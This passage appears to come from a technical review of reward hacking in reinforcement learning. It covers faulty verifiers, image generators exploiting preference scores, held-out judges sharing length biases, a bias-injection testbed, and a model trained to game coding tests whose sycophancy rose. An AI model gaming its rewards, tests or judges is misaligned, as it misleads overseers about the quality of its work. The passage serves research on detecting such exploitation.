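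The four main runs differed only in subject and verifier, so comparing them tests the effect of repairing the verifier. Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. Faulty checking therefore caused 58% of the medical decline and 81% of the science decline. The rest may come from the rubrics, although the strong verifier also makes mistakes. Each configuration had only one training run, so these percentages could change with another seed. A further experiment is needed to test whether completeness still rises when training penalizes false and irrelevant claims.

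### Several rewards for one image

Developers may hope that when one reward is faulty, others used alongside it will compensate. Ba and colleagues tested this in their image-generation experiments, which used two caption-matching scores (CLIP and ICT) and two human-preference scores (HPS and HP). They counted how often a trained generator's image beat the original generator's on all four scores (joint domination) and how often it lost on all four (joint collapse).

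| Trained on | Joint domination | Joint collapse |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HPS alone | 8.0% | 3.1% |
| All four, equally weighted | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Ba and colleagues' method | 17.1% | 2.4% |

Ba and colleagues present joint collapse as a sign of reward hacking, but testing for it can easily miss exploitation of a single reward. The generator trained on HPS beat the original on HPS for 88.3% of prompts, so at most 11.7% of its images could lose on all four scores, however bad they looked. Low joint domination doesn't identify exploitation either, because a real trade-off also lowers some scores.

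The pictures are more informative. Training on HPS led to over-saturated colours and vertical stripes, and training on CLIP led to pixelated textures. Nobody wants stripes, so no weighting of the objectives would justify them. A vision-language model wrote these descriptions, and human experts separately labelled 200 samples for signs of reward hacking. GPT-4o, which monitored training, agreed with the experts on 90.5% of those samples.

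Even with expert labels, it can be hard to tell which reward a generator is exploiting. For one prompt, experts judged that exploitation of HPS began at step 200, yet the average HPS score fell from 0.256 at step 100 to 0.224 at step 500. A generator that was exploiting HPS successfully should have raised the score. In a separate study, ten annotators preferred images from Ba and colleagues' method to the original generator's 76% of the time. They didn't compare the generators trained on a single reward with the original, so the study doesn't show whether people thought those generators had become worse.

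### Judges with the same faults

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treats a growing gap between their scores as the sign of reward hacking. The paper argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide a growing gap, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

This is true of a fixed bias, but many biases grow as the policy changes. Suppose the real quality of answers falls from 60 to 55 during training while their length doubles, and both judges give a bonus for length that grows from 0 to 10. Both scores rise from 60 to 65, and no gap appears. Conversely, if only the held-out judge penalizes long answers, its score may fall even though the answers are no worse.

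Using a judge from another company may not solve this. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites evidence that GPT-4 favors long answers, as many reward models do. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Both verifiers accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that the answer didn't make, or gave credit for loosely related material. The panel's judges agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, but Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out that the panel shares some of the verifiers' faults. Updating the judge during training may also fail, since Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots.

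One way to test a held-out judge is to give the training judge a known fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed that adds biases to the training judge. If a developer adds a bonus for self-praise and the held-out judge also scores the resulting answers higher, the held-out judge can't be trusted to detect self-praise.

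A held-out judge can also become a target indirectly. A developer who tries 50 training settings and keeps the one the judge scores highest has optimised for that judge, including its mistakes. Exploits can spread without such selection. Beigi and colleagues trained a model to game coding tests and found that its sycophancy rose by 22.5%, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy directly. A reward model used as the held-out objective is no safer if training uses it directly, as the language-model setting in *Correlated Proxies* showed. Developers should therefore keep one judge out of every decision until the end and check that judge against blind human ratings.

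### Whose preferences count

People's judgements have a different limitation, because people want different things. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as varying between annotators, but the standard reward model gives each answer a single score, r, and predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

This formula has no term for who is choosing. Suppose 70% of the annotators like detailed answers and 30% like brief ones. Training makes the answers longer, so average satisfaction rises from 6 to 8 in the first group and falls from 6 to 4 in the second. The average across all annotators rises from 6 to 6.8. In a held-out panel with the opposite mix, it falls from 6 to 5.2.

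The proxy has risen and the held-out score has fallen, but the reward model correctly predicted what its annotators wanted, so the result is a trade-off between two groups. If satisfaction had fallen in both groups while the reward rose, exploitation would be the better explanation. Developers can distinguish these cases only if they record which group each rater belongs to and report the groups separately. They should also test a model that adjusts the length of its answers to each user. If it satisfies both groups at least as well as the current model, and one group better, the second group's loss was unnecessary.
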